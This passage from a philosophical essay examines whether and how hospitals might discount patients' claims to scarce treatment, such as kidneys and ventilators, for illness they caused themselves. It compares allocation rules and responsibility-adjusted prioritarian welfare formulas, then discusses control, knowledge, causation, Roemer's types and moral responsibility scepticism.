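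The political theorist Andreas Albertsen replies that the shortage of organs causes the harshness, since any rule would leave someone untreated. The shortage does explain why someone goes without, but as De Marco observes, the policy is largely responsible for that person being Blair.

Some rules do better than others at matching the loss to the fault. Suppose a hospital gives each patient a score on medical grounds and treats the patient with the higher score first. B's fault might be slight, such as drinking a little more than doctors advised for a few years, or serious, such as drinking heavily for decades despite repeated warnings and offers of help. The hospital could take this into account in three ways:

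- **Tie-break:** if the scores are equal, A gets the kidney.
- **Weighted lottery:** if the scores are equal, the hospital draws lots, but B's ticket counts for 0.9 of A's if the fault is slight and 0.5 if it is serious.
- **Points penalty:** B loses 2 points for a slight fault and 10 for a serious one, and the higher score then wins.

These numbers are invented, but they show how differently the rules behave. The table gives each patient's chance of getting the kidney.

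| Rule | Equal scores, slight fault | Equal scores, serious fault | B 5 points ahead, slight fault | B 5 points ahead, serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-break | A 100%, B 0% | A 100%, B 0% | A 0%, B 100% | A 0%, B 100% |
| Weighted lottery | A 53%, B 47% | A 67%, B 33% | A 0%, B 100% | A 0%, B 100% |
| Points penalty | A 100%, B 0% | A 100%, B 0% | A 0%, B 100% | A 100%, B 0% |

If the hospital ignored conduct and tossed a coin between patients with equal scores, B would have a 50 percent chance. The tie-break reduces that to zero, however small B's fault was. The points penalty does the same, and if the fault is serious, it also counts against B when B has the better medical case. When the scores are equal, only the weighted lottery reduces B's chance less for a slight fault (about 3 percentage points) than for a serious one (about 17).

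The tie-break applies only when nothing else separates the patients, so whether it is the mildest of these rules depends on how often they tie. Exact ties will be rare if scores run from 0 to 1,000. But if doctors sort patients into three broad groups, many comparisons will end in a tie, and B's drinking could decide the matter nearly every time.

But the lottery sometimes saves a patient who is at fault over one who is blameless. Suppose there are a hundred pairs of patients with equal scores, each pair has one kidney between them, and one member of each pair is slightly at fault. Under the tie-break, the hundred people who die are all at fault. Under the weighted lottery, about 53 of them are at fault and the other 47 did nothing wrong. The number of deaths is the same, but anyone who accepts the luck egalitarian argument will think the lottery gives the kidney to the wrong person almost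 half the time. The lottery is also proportionate only in the chances it gives, since a slightly careless patient who loses the draw loses just as much as a very reckless one. Segall suggests it only for people who remain uneasy about always putting the blameless patient first.

The possibility of mistakes strengthens the case for it. De Marco notes that if a hospital wrongly judges Blair to be at fault, any reduction in her claim is too harsh, and that if it wrongly clears her, it may be too harsh on Ingrid. On the figures above, a blameless B judged slightly at fault would lose a 50 percent chance of the kidney under the tie-break and about 3 percentage points under the lottery. So a hospital that can't measure fault accurately should be reluctant to let a slight difference decide who lives. If it uses a tie-break at all, it should probably do so only for serious, well-documented faults.

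Some scarce treatments are easier to divide than a kidney. Robert Truog, a doctor and bioethicist, has proposed giving everyone who needs a ventilator a limited time on one. Park and Davies point out that people who want to take vaccination into account could give more time to patients who were more fully vaccinated. Doctors would then have to take ventilators away from patients who still needed them, which many people oppose. The loss might still be disproportionate, because a patient who needs ten days on a ventilator and gets eight may die anyway.

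## Writing responsibility into a formula for social welfare

Before a hospital can build a responsibility discount into software, someone has to write the discount as a formula. The obvious approach is to adjust an existing social welfare function.

### Why the usual formulas ignore conduct

Let u₁ be how well the first person's life goes as a whole, u₂ how well the second person's goes, and so on for all n people affected. A utilitarian social welfare function adds these numbers together, and the outcome with the highest total is the best:

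W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

A *prioritarian* function, which gives extra weight to the worse off, puts each number through another function, g, before adding:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

Here g must be strictly increasing, so that extra well-being always raises the score, and strictly concave, so that each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. The square root meets both conditions. Raising someone's well-being from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to its square root, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.27.

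In *Prioritarianism*, Arneson compares Dolores, who is mentally ill and often homeless, with Felicity, who owns about 100 yachts. Dolores has a lifetime well-being of 800 and Felicity 10,000. You can give one of them a bowl of ice cream, which would add three units for Felicity but one for Dolores, whose teeth are bad. A utilitarian gives it to Felicity. A formula that adds up the square roots of their well-being gives it to Dolores, because her one unit raises the total by 0.018 and Felicity's three units raise it by 0.015. Arneson asks us to assume that Dolores isn't at fault for her situation, but both formulas would give the same results if she were.

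That is why A and B tie. If both are at 50 and the kidney would raise either of them to 60, the two outcomes are (60, 50) and (50, 60). These lists contain the same numbers, so they have the same total whatever g is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) calls this property Anonymity. The entry uses it and two other conditions to define welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters in ranking outcomes. Under Pareto Indifference, two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Under Strong Pareto, one outcome is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

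Prioritarianism can even favour people who chose badly. If their choices have left them worse off than others, their gains get extra weight.

### Jack and Jill

Two philosophers, Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom (2018), in *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*, propose a way to remove this extra weight. They replace each person's actual well-being, u, with v, the well-being that the person could normally expect given the circumstances outside their control:

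W = g(v₁) + g(v₂) + … + g(vₙ)

If Jill's choices have left her worse off than she could have expected, her v is higher than her u, and the formula treats her as better off than she is. By contrast, someone who has looked after their health unusually well has a v below their u, so the formula gives them more priority than their actual condition would.

In the published example, Jack doesn't smoke and has a welfare level of 90, while Jill smokes and has a level of 70. A health service can choose between a general programme (Policy A in the paper), which adds 4 to each of them, and a smoking-disease programme (Policy B), which adds 8 to Jill. Both add 8 in total, so a utilitarian is indifferent, and the choice depends entirely on how much priority Jill gets. The table uses the square root for g.

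| Jill's starting level in the formula | General programme | Smoking programme | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, her actual well-being | √94 + √74 = 18.298 | √90 + √78 = 18.319 | Smoking |
| 90, if she is fully responsible | √94 + √94 = 19.391 | √90 + √98 = 19.386 | General |
| 80, if she also has a disability | √94 + √84 = 18.861 | √90 + √88 = 18.868 | Smoking |

The second row assumes that Jill and Jack have the same circumstances. Non-smokers average 90, so Jill could have expected 90, and the formula treats her as Jack's equal. In the third row, Jill was born with a disability, and non-smokers with that disability average 80. She is therefore responsible for only 10 of the 20 points between her and Jack, which gives her enough priority for the smoking programme to win.

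The two programmes tie when Jill's v is 86, for every g and not just the square root, because the general programme then produces the numbers 94 and 90 and the smoking programme produces 90 and 94. So the smoking programme ranks higher if circumstances account for more than 4 of the 20 points, and the general programme ranks higher if they account for less.

Whoever sets v therefore decides which programme gets the money. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom use smoking only as an illustration, and they accept that biology or social conditions may explain much of it. In *On Responsibility-Sensitive Egalitarian Ethics*, Devooght (2004) describes how theorists disagree about the "responsibility cut", the line between what people are responsible for and what they aren't. Rawls and Dworkin hold people responsible for their preferences, even ones they never chose, while Cohen and Arneson hold them responsible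 only for voluntary choices. If Jill grew up among smokers and came to like smoking without really deciding to, her v might be 90 on the first view and much lower on the second. If Devooght is right that it is up to society to assign responsibility, a programmer who picks a value for v is making a political decision.

### How large the discount turns out to be

The adjustment never puts Jill behind Jack, but it can put B far behind A. A's kidneys failed for reasons outside A's control, so A's v equals A's actual well-being, which is 50 without the kidney and 60 with it. Suppose that people in B's circumstances who don't drink heavily have an average well-being of 90. B's v is then 90 without the kidney and 100 with it, so the formula treats B, who is dying, as someone in excellent health.

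With square roots, a transplant adds 0.67 to W if A gets it and 0.51 if B does, so B's ten units count for about three-quarters as much as A's. That figure depends on both g and v, and nobody chose it. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom mention a common family of functions, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which a number γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off get. The function is utilitarian when γ is 0, equivalent to the square root when γ is 0.5, and equivalent to the logarithm when γ is 1. As γ grows, the worst-off person gets closer to absolute priority.

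| γ | Weight of B's ten units compared with A's | Units B must gain to match A's ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 38.6 |

So a utilitarian who uses v gives B no discount, and the more priority someone gives to the badly off, the less B's gain counts. This seems backwards, because B is in fact as badly off as A. Someone might reasonably want strong priority for the worse off and only a slight discount for drinking, but with v at 90 this formula doesn't allow both.

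We still have a good reason to lower B's v. C drank exactly as B did and stayed healthy, so much of the 40-point gap between B's actual well-being and B's v may be bad luck. *Egalitarianism, option luck* defends the principle that people should never be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky, even when they chose the gamble. If heavy drinking lowers the average drinker's well-being by 4 points, as in the earlier invented figures for B and C, B's v would be 54 instead of 90, and B's weight at a γ of 0.5 would be 0.97.

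The definition of v also doesn't match the published example. If Jill had never smoked, a programme for smoking-related diseases would have done nothing for her. Taken literally, the definition therefore puts the well-being she could normally expect at 90 with or without the programme, which makes the programme worthless. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom avoid this by adding the programme's actual benefit to her v, which makes 98. A system coded from the definition instead of the example would give no value to a transplant for B, even when nobody else needs the kidney. This would come close to the policy of exclusion, and the programmer might not notice until the system had turned someone away.

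### Giving desert its own weight

Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom present their formula as a version of Arneson's *responsibility-catering prioritarianism*, but Arneson doesn't use a hypothetical level of well-being. In his theory, a benefit has more moral value if it is larger, if the recipient's lifetime prospects are worse, and if the recipient deserves it more. In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism* (2016), Adler writes a theory of this kind as a sum in which each person contributes f(u, d), where d measures how deserving they are. Desert might mean prudence or moral conscientiousness.

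One simple choice is f = d × √u. If A's d is 1 and B's is 0.75, equal gains from the same starting point count three-quarters as much for B, whatever γ is. A programmer could therefore set the discount for drinking without changing the priority given to the worse off. This looks like an improvement, but Adler shows that it can go badly wrong when people's desert depends on what we choose. His example compares these two outcomes:

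| | Sofia | Gabriel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome x | well-being 100, desert 2: 20 | well-being 25, desert 3: 15 | 35 |
| Outcome z | well-being 98, desert 3: 29.7 | well-being 24, desert 2: 9.8 | 39.5 |

Sofia and Gabriel are both worse off in z, yet z has the higher score, which violates Strong Pareto. Sofia's desert multiplies a much larger number than Gabriel's, so the total rises when she becomes more deserving and he becomes less so. It is hard to see how z could be more just overall when it is worse for both of them, though someone who cares about desert could reply that it is better in one way.

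The problem could arise for a health department choosing between an alcohol campaign and a new ward, because its choice affects how prudently people will live. If the department followed the formula, it might choose the option that is worse for everyone. The problem doesn't arise for A and B, since nothing the hospital does with the kidney can change how much B drank.

Adler considers several repairs and rejects them all. One is to use desert only to break ties between outcomes that are otherwise equally good. This is compatible with Strong Pareto but violates continuity, the condition that if one outcome is better than another, a small enough change in people's well-being won't reverse the ranking. He concludes that desert shouldn't affect the strength of people's claims, and suggests that luck egalitarians might do better to compare opportunities for well-being. Adler later defended a desert-neutral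 ranking of outcomes in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*.

Fred Feldman's *desert-adjusted utilitarianism* adjusts the value of each pleasure or pain according to how far the recipient deserves it, with no separate priority for the worse off. But in *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius finds two different ideas in Feldman's work. On the merit idea, a pleasure is worth more if the person who gets it is more deserving. On the fit idea, value depends on how closely people's pleasure matches what they deserve. Feldman's stated principles express the merit idea, since under them positive desert makes pleasure better. Yet he gives a value of −49 to a life with one unit of pleasure if the person deserved 100, which only the fit idea can explain.

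If B is less deserving than A, the merit idea gives B's gains less weight from the start, while on the fit idea they may count in full until B reaches the level B deserves. Suppose a life's value is its well-being minus the distance between that and what the person deserves. A and B are at 50, A deserves 80 and B deserves 60. Ten more units would bring either of them ten units closer to what they deserve, so the two transplants are equally good. If B deserves only 50, the same gain takes B ten units past that level, and the added distance cancels the gain. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) identifies a third reading, which combines merit and fit, and argues that none of the three is adequate.

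Drinking might not even lower B's desert. The factors Feldman lists include moral worthiness, conscientious effort, and having had too much or too little pleasure in the past. If B's drinking years were miserable, B might deserve more pleasure because of them.

### When circumstances and effort interact

To set v, we have to separate the effects of people's choices from the effects of their circumstances. This is easy if the two simply add up. Tungodden (2001), in *Responsibility and Redistribution*, imagines two workers with these incomes before tax:

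| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| More talented worker | 100 | 20 |
| Less talented worker | 80 | 0 |

The government wants both *compensation*, which is economists' term for removing inequalities due to talent, and natural or liberal *reward*, their term for leaving alone inequalities due to effort. Effort adds 80 to either worker's income, so the government can achieve both by using taxes to give 90 to anyone who works hard and 10 to anyone who doesn't.

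Now suppose the less talented worker earns only 70 with high effort, so effort adds 80 for one worker and 70 for the other. If neither works hard, they earn 20 between them and get 10 each. If both work hard and keep everything their effort adds, they end up with 90 and 80. They worked equally hard, so the difference must be due to talent, and the government has failed to compensate for it. It could give them 85 each instead, but then the more talented worker would keep only 75 of the 80 their effort added. The government can't fully compensate for differences in talent and also let both workers keep everything their effort adds.

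*Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006) reviews many versions of this conflict. In one example, effort makes people benefit more from each unit of resources. Full compensation for a poor background then requires giving 5 units to poor people who make little effort and only 4.33 to poor people who make a lot. *A liberal egalitarian paradox* (Cappelen and Tungodden, 2006) shows that no robust system of rewards satisfies both a minimal egalitarian requirement and a minimal liberal one.

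Alcohol and a person's constitution could interact in the same way, if the same drinking destroys B's kidneys and leaves another person's unharmed partly because of their genes. If the hospital holds B responsible for all the harm from drinking, it also holds B responsible for having a weak constitution. To compensate B fully for that constitution, it has to treat B like a drinker who never became ill.

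Tungodden suggests holding people responsible only for the effects that their effort would have had whatever their talent. In the second example, the more talented worker is responsible for 70 of the 80, and the other 10 goes into a pool that everyone shares. By the same reasoning, B would be responsible only for the harm that heavy drinking would do to even the sturdiest person. If C's constitution protected C, that harm might be zero, and B's interests would not be discounted. The proposal is attractive because it doesn't hold B responsible for bad genes, but Tungodden proves that even this weaker form of reward sometimes conflicts with full compensation.

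Economists also disagree about what it means to accept an inequality. A government that accepts inequalities due to effort might leave them alone, or it might disregard them and put resources wherever they do the most good. In Fleurbaey and Maniquet's main example, hard-working people benefit more from resources, so disregarding the inequality raises their well-being from 18 to 27 and lowers that of people who make little effort from 6 to 3. In another example, people who make little effort benefit more, so their well-being rises from 3.3 to 6.9 while that of hard-working people falls from 14.4 to 12.4. So a hospital that did not object to drinkers being worse off might still treat them first if they had the most to gain.

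Fleurbaey and Peragine's *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity* traces the conflict between compensation and reward to when we compare people. We can compare their options before taking their effort into account, or compare results among people who made the same effort. The paper proves that the main reward principles are compatible with compensating people for worse options, but not with equalising the results of equal effort. A health department can do a lot to improve people's options by opening clinics or cleaning up the air. A system that ranks transplant patients deals with people who have already made their choices and become ill, so the conflict will be much harder to avoid.

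### Welfarism and other people's gambles

The adjusted formula isn't welfarist in the usual sense, because its total doesn't depend only on how well off people are. With B's v at 90 and square roots for g, the total is 17.23 if A gets the kidney and 17.07 if B does. This violates Anonymity, because the two lists of actual well-being contain the same numbers. A weaker version of Anonymity, similar to one that Adler discusses, would require equal totals only if A and B swapped their histories as well as their well-being. The formula can meet that condition, so it is still impartial between people who have behaved in the same way.

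Welfarism has its own difficulty with people's choices, which matters if someone sees the point above as a reason to reject the adjustment. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) describes two people with the same moderate illness. One medicine will cure one of them completely and leave the other ill, and each has a 50 percent chance of being cured. Another medicine is certain to give both a partial recovery. If a full cure is worth 10, a partial recovery 5 and continued illness 0, a utilitarian is indifferent between the medicines. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of these values scores the gamble at 3.16 and the partial recovery at 4.47, and so always chooses the partial recovery.

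Now suppose both patients understand the odds and would rather gamble. Respecting their choice means using the riskier medicine. Its two possible outcomes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), are equally good, so the gamble can be better than the safe medicine only if each outcome is better than (5, 5). If both patients were cautious instead, the same reasoning would make (5, 5) better. The well-being numbers are the same in both cases, so if the patients' shared preference should decide which medicine is better, well-being can't be all that matters.

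Using v doesn't solve this problem. If we credit each patient with the 5 units they could expect from the gamble, the two medicines score the same, although both patients want the risky one. Cibinel also shows that non-welfarist theories that respect such preferences have a drawback. They either fail to respect the value of welfare in some important way or weight people's well-being differently according to their attitudes to risk, even in choices that involve no risk. Such weighting is somewhat like a responsibility discount, except that it depends on people's attitudes to risk and not on anything they did.

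Respecting B's choice to drink is a reason not to stop B from drinking, but it doesn't settle who should get the kidney. Cibinel's argument doesn't support the view that respecting the choice means making B live with the result. The two patients in his example want the same gamble, and each accepts the chance of losing, whereas A never agreed to a gamble with B, and B may never have heard of a rule that puts drinkers second.

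### What a programmer would have to specify

Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom say that much work remains before anyone could use their formula in practice. To code it for a transplant list, somebody would have to decide at least the following:

- **The well-being scale.** The numbers must be comparable between people, so that A's 50 means the same as B's 50. They must also cover whole lives and not just health, if the formula is to give priority to people whose lives have gone badly.
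- **The strength of priority.** Somebody has to choose γ, and in this formula that choice also affects the size of the discount.
- **The comparison group.** Jill's v came from the average for *non-smokers* in her circumstances. But in a town where nearly everyone smokes, the well-being she could "normally" expect may be a smoker's. Roemer would compare her with other people who share her circumstances.
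- **The conditions for responsibility.** Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom would adjust someone's score only if they chose voluntarily, with enough control and enough knowledge of the risks. If the programmer treats this as a simple cut-off, B's v jumps from 50 to 90 as soon as B crosses it, and B's weight at a γ of 0.5 drops from 1 to 0.76. A gradual scale would avoid the jump but would need much better evidence about B.
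- **Luck and treatment.** The code must specify whether B answers for the actual damage or for the average damage among heavy drinkers, and how to add the benefit of a transplant to v.
- **Missing records.** If the hospital knows little about a patient's past, the programmer could set v equal to u. Patients who told their doctors about their drinking would then do worse than patients who hid it.

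Surveys might supply some of the weights, but they can't show how much control B had. The programmer would also need to know whether the formula should apply to transplants at all. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom say one could argue for leaving responsibility out of health care for smokers, because health care should be equally available to everyone. If a hospital took the same view of drinkers, it would set v equal to u for every patient, and A and B would be tied again.

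## When a person is responsible for an illness or injury

The luck egalitarian argument for preferring A assumed that B needs a kidney because of a free and informed choice. Philosophers usually divide this assumption into two conditions, which Fystro and colleagues describe. Under the control condition, B must have had enough control over the drinking, which some philosophers take to mean that B could have done otherwise. Under the epistemic condition, B must have been able to foresee the likely consequences, or must reasonably have been expected to foresee them. The drinking must also have caused the kidney failure.

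These conditions are fairly easy to apply to some injuries. Bob took a few seconds to decide to overtake before a blind curve, and every driver knows the danger. If he had swerved because of a wasp in the car, a variation Fystro and colleagues discuss, he would have had much less control. Illnesses caused by how someone lives are harder to assess because they result from thousands of small acts. In the collection edited by Davies and colleagues, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people may be responsible for some of these acts without being responsible for needing treatment.

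### Control over a habit

The most influential test of control, from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, is roughly that people control what they do if they can recognise good reasons to act differently and would respond to some of them. Levy points out that even people with addictions pass this test. Heroin users will not inject with a police officer standing beside them, and cocaine users have stayed off the drug for long periods in exchange for vouchers for treats such as cinema tickets. Most people with addictions seem to stop eventually without help, often when they find a new job or have a baby. So even if B was addicted to alcohol, it doesn't follow that B had no control.

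But Levy doubts that the test suits habits. Philosophers designed it for single acts with something important at stake, such as crimes. Very little depends on whether B has one more drink tonight, and B may hardly be thinking about it. B would have stopped for a police officer, but we can't infer from that how hard it was to stop on an ordinary evening.

Rebecca Brown, in the same collection, describes experiments on how habits work. A rat that has recently learned to press a lever for food soon stops pressing when it isn't hungry. After much longer training, it keeps pressing anyway. Human habits are rarely this rigid, but someone who sincerely wants to snack less may still empty a bowl of peanuts without noticing. The philosopher Bill Pollard would say that this person is in control, because they could intervene at any moment. Brown worries that they can intervene only if they notice what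 they are doing, and people can carry out habits without paying attention.

We could instead hold people responsible for acquiring the habit. A drunk driver can't drive safely but could have left the car at home, and B could perhaps have avoided becoming a heavy drinker. Philosophers call this *tracing*. It makes B responsible only if B could have foreseen, back then, both the habit and the harm it would do. Many people start smoking or drinking as teenagers, when they have less self-control and are worse at judging risks. Some have a genetic vulnerability they don't know about. If two people try a drug in the same circumstances and only one becomes addicted, Levy thinks it seems unfair to hold that one more responsible.

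When we trace a person's obesity back to earlier choices, we may find that they had little control over those either. Rekha Nath, a philosopher who also contributed to the collection, says that obesity is highly heritable and that many people learn to like junk food as small children. She reports that about 98 percent of the food advertising aimed at American children on television is for unhealthy products. Adults who try to change usually fail. According to a review she cites, diet, exercise and counselling produce an average weight loss of 5 to 10 percent at best. Levy adds that a smoker can follow the rule "never smoke again", but nobody can give up eating. Someone trying to follow the rule "do not overeat" can't tell from it whether to accept a slice of a friend's birthday cake.

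Nath allows that some obese people may be responsible for their weight, but she thinks that many have too little control to deserve a penalty and that a health system can't reliably identify the others. Weight is also poor evidence of behaviour, since some obese people exercise and eat well while some thin people do neither.

It seems best to treat control as a matter of degree. The philosopher Dana Nelkin, in another chapter, bases responsibility on the *quality of opportunity* a person had to act well. This depends on the person's abilities and situation, and people who would have found it very difficult to act well are less to blame for failing. Nelkin gives no formula for the minimum opportunity required, but suggests that people are responsible when it would not be unreasonable to expect them to act well. On her account, a hospital can't determine how responsible B is from the words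 "heavy drinker" in B's medical notes.

### What the person knew

Chan and colleagues compare what patients know with the levels of knowledge in American criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a guide, a person can cause a death knowingly, recklessly (aware of a high risk but not certain of the result) or negligently (unaware of a risk a reasonable person would have noticed). Someone who had no access to the relevant information is not even negligent. The same distinctions apply to people who harm themselves. A man who eats peanuts knowing he is allergic is more responsible for his reaction than one who knows only that such allergies are common. A man who has never heard of them is the least responsible of the three.

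Philosophers disagree about whether patients are responsible for harm from a risk they didn't know about but could have discovered. Suppose a nurse gives B a leaflet about alcohol and kidney disease, and B throws it away unread. Some philosophers hold that B is responsible because B could and should have known the risk. Nelkin finds it hard to see how people have a real opportunity to avoid a harm they are unaware of, unless they are responsible for being unaware. On the view she developed with Samuel Rickless, B is responsible only if B earlier had a chance to do something that B reasonably believed would make the harm significantly less likely. B had such a chance if B suspected that the leaflet contained an important warning, but not if B took it for an advertisement.

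Judging B's responsibility also requires deciding what exactly B needed to know. Almost everyone knows that heavy drinking is unhealthy, but B might have known about the risk of liver disease and not kidney disease. Nath notes that people similarly know too much junk food is bad for them, but not how much is too much or when an occasional doughnut will turn into a habit. Levy adds that exaggerated warnings can backfire. Teenagers who hear that one dose of a drug leads to addiction, and then see friends take it without becoming addicted, may conclude that the risk is small.

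A hospital could require only that B knew drinking was a serious health risk. This seems reasonable, because a person who ignores a known risk of liver failure can hardly complain if their kidneys fail instead. But B would then be responsible only for taking a serious risk with their health, not for getting this particular disease.

### Whether the behaviour caused the illness

Doctors can rarely prove that smoking caused one patient's disease, but they can estimate the probability by comparing smokers with similar people who don't smoke. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 non-smokers get a disease, and 20 in every 1,000 smokers. The *relative risk*, or RR, is the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk, which is 2. We would have expected 10 of the 20 sick smokers to fall ill anyway, so smoking accounts for the other 10. The probability that it caused the disease in any one of them is therefore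 50 percent. The general formula is:

Probability that smoking caused the disease = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Probability that the behaviour caused the illness |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 20 | 95% |

Long-term heavy smokers are near the bottom of this table for lung cancer and much nearer the top for heart disease and many other common illnesses. In the invented figures used earlier, 1 in 100 abstainers and 5 in 100 heavy drinkers had kidney failure. That is a relative risk of 5, so there is an 80 percent chance that drinking caused B's kidney failure and a 20 percent chance that B would have needed the transplant anyway.

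The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The two groups are otherwise alike.** If smokers also tend to work in dustier places, dust may explain some of their extra illness. If allowing for dust reduces the relative risk from 2 to 1.5, the probability falls from 50 to 33 percent.
- **The average applies to this patient.** Suppose half of all smokers have a gene that makes smoking triple their risk, and smoking does not affect the other half. The average relative risk is still 2, but the probability is 67 percent for a sick smoker with the gene and zero for one without it.
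- **Smoking adds cases and does not just bring them forward.** If smoking gives someone at 55 a disease they would otherwise have got at 75, a study that counts only how many people ever fall ill will miss the effect. The true probability that smoking contributed would then be higher than the formula implies.

Even if drinking caused the disease, B may not have controlled the particular acts that did the damage. Levy distinguishes three ways repeated behaviour can cause illness. Each act may add a little risk, as each cigarette probably does. Acts may be harmless until their total passes some threshold, which may be true of eating sugar. Or a single act may do all the damage, as when someone shares needles eighty times and catches hepatitis on one of those occasions. The person's responsibility might then depend on how much control they had on that one occasion, which nobody can identify.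 Levy notes that the other occasions can matter too, because they may have made the harmful one more likely.

If a behavior causes illness only past a threshold, luck again affects who counts as having caused their own illness. One person may stop just before the threshold and another just after it, although neither knows where it is. If both later fall ill, only the second caused their own illness, even though they behaved almost identically.

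Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that drinking caused B's kidney failure, and a 60 percent chance that B had enough control and knowledge to be responsible for the drinking. If the two are independent, the chance that B is responsible for the kidney failure is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. A hospital that concluded B was responsible would then be more likely wrong than right, even though each condition probably holds.

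### Comparing people with others like them

People with little money tend to have worse options. Nath points out that poor Americans are more likely to live where fresh food is scarce and fast food is common. Levy argues that poverty also weakens self-control, partly because it exposes people to more stress and temptation. In *Responsibility and the recursion problem*, Davies distinguishes choices that are difficult from choices that are costly. Eating well is difficult for someone who doesn't know which foods are healthy. For someone who can't afford both food and heating, either choice is costly, because both hunger and cold are bad for health.

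The economist John Roemer has proposed a way to allow for this without giving up on responsibility. Society first decides which facts about people count as circumstances beyond their control, such as their sex, their race and their parents' education. It then groups people who share the same circumstances into *types* and compares each person's behaviour with that of others in the same type. People at the same rank within their types count as equally responsible, even if they behave very differently.

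Roemer illustrates this with smoking among steelworkers and college professors. The figures below are invented.

| Share of the type who smoked for less time | Steelworkers | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 20 years | 5 years |
| 75% | 30 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 38 years | 20 years |

Roemer would treat a steelworker who smoked for 20 years as exactly as responsible as a professor who smoked for 5, because each smoked for the median time in their occupation. He would hold a professor who smoked for 20 years more responsible than either, because 90 percent of professors smoked for less time. If she and the steelworker both got lung disease, he would have the stronger claim to help, even though both smoked for 20 years.

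Roemer reasons that the typical amount of smoking among steelworkers is a fact about their circumstances that no individual steelworker chose, but each can influence whether he smokes more or less than others in his position. Comparing people only with others in their position answers the objection that choices follow income and upbringing, at least for the circumstances that society puts on the list. It is also fairer than exempting everyone below some level of income because, as Nath notes, many people who aren't poor also have little control over their weight.

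But the result depends heavily on how society defines the types. Suppose half of the steelworkers had parents who smoked, and the median person in that half smoked for 28 years, compared with 12 in the other half. If society treats the two halves as separate types, the steelworker who smoked for 20 years counts as more careful than most of his type if his parents smoked and less careful than most if they didn't, even though his own behavior is the same. With a single type for everyone, he would count as a heavier smoker than the professors. With enough circumstances on the list, he would be the only member of his type and couldn't be compared with anyone.

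Roemer lets each society decide politically which circumstances go on the list. That is a reasonable way to design a subsidy, but it doesn't show that the steelworker could have smoked less. Any circumstance that society leaves out, such as a gene that makes nicotine more addictive, will look like a difference in how responsibly people behaved.

### When a penalty makes the next choice harder

Luck egalitarians often say that people should bear the consequences of their choices only if they started with fair opportunities. Davies argues that a fair start may not be enough, because of what he calls the *recursion problem*. Poor health makes it harder to find work, finish an education or afford decent housing, and these setbacks make it harder to look after one's health. A hospital that delays treatment because of a patient's unhealthy choice can start this cycle or make it worse.

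Suppose Solomon, the heavy drinker who refused his doctor's help, has a painful hip, and the hospital puts him a year further back in the queue because he drinks. He can't stand for long, so he loses his job. He is now poorer, in pain and at home all day, and he drinks more. When he next needs treatment, the hospital finds a worse drinking history and moves him back again. He may have had a fair opportunity to choose well at the beginning, but the penalty has helped to take that opportunity away.

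Davies considers three ways to limit the harm. A hospital could stop holding a patient responsible once their losses were out of proportion to how irresponsibly they had behaved, but it would need very detailed information to know when to do this. It could refuse to let anyone fall below some minimum, perhaps the ability to compete for the jobs they could otherwise have expected to get, though the minimum is hard to define. Or it could hold people responsible only in ways that help them choose better in future, such as by combining a burden with practical support. Davies isn't sure that any of these is satisfactory. His argument doesn't apply to taxes on alcohol and tobacco, which people pay before they need treatment.

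The recursion problem does not really apply to A and B, because whoever goes without the kidney will probably die within a year. It is a stronger objection to longer waits and higher charges, which seem milder but can harm the same patient repeatedly. It also matters for B's history, because earlier illness, unemployment or refusals of care may have made it harder for B to stop drinking. Luck affects whether people develop the ability to choose well, and a hospital that examines only the latest choice will miss this.

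### Serious doubt and serious harm

Some philosophers deny that anyone is ever morally responsible in a way that makes them deserve a penalty. Shaw (2024), in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*, sets out the usual argument. If earlier causes determine everything we do, then our genes and upbringing, which we didn't choose, made our decisions inevitable. If some of our decisions are instead partly random, the randomness gives us no more control over them. Either way, B doesn't deserve to lose anything for drinking.

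Many philosophers reject this argument. They think B can be responsible even if B's decisions had earlier causes, provided that B could understand reasons and respond to them. But Shaw's main argument does not depend on the sceptics being right. She argues that we should not seriously harm people unless we are very confident that the harm is justified. Courts follow a similar principle when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Since experts still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible, and control and knowledge are hard to establish for any particular patient, she concludes that hospitals should not impose serious harm on the basis of responsibility. She is less worried about small burdens such as a cigarette tax.

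Shaw also questions whether harming one's own health is wrong enough to deserve a penalty. She imagines Carl, a conscientious doctor who neglects his own health while looking after his family and volunteering in his community. Damien is selfish and makes his money from unhealthy products but takes excellent care of himself. A policy that penalises people for damaging their own health would penalise Carl and not Damien, even if it were meant to make citizens do their share for each other.

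Her argument from doubt is strong when nobody else needs the treatment, but weaker for A and B, because giving the kidney to B would harm A just as seriously. Levy therefore considers a lower standard of proof, under which a hospital would only need to find that B was more likely than not responsible. Whether that standard is right depends on how bad each possible mistake is. If B isn't responsible, the two should have equal chances, so always choosing A wrongly deprives B of a 50 percent chance of the kidney. If B is responsible and that ought to decide the matter, holding a lottery wrongly deprives A of a 50 percent chance. If these mistakes are equally bad, the hospital should choose A only when B is more than 50 percent likely to be responsible. If wrongly penalising B is three times as bad, the likelihood must be more than 75 percent.

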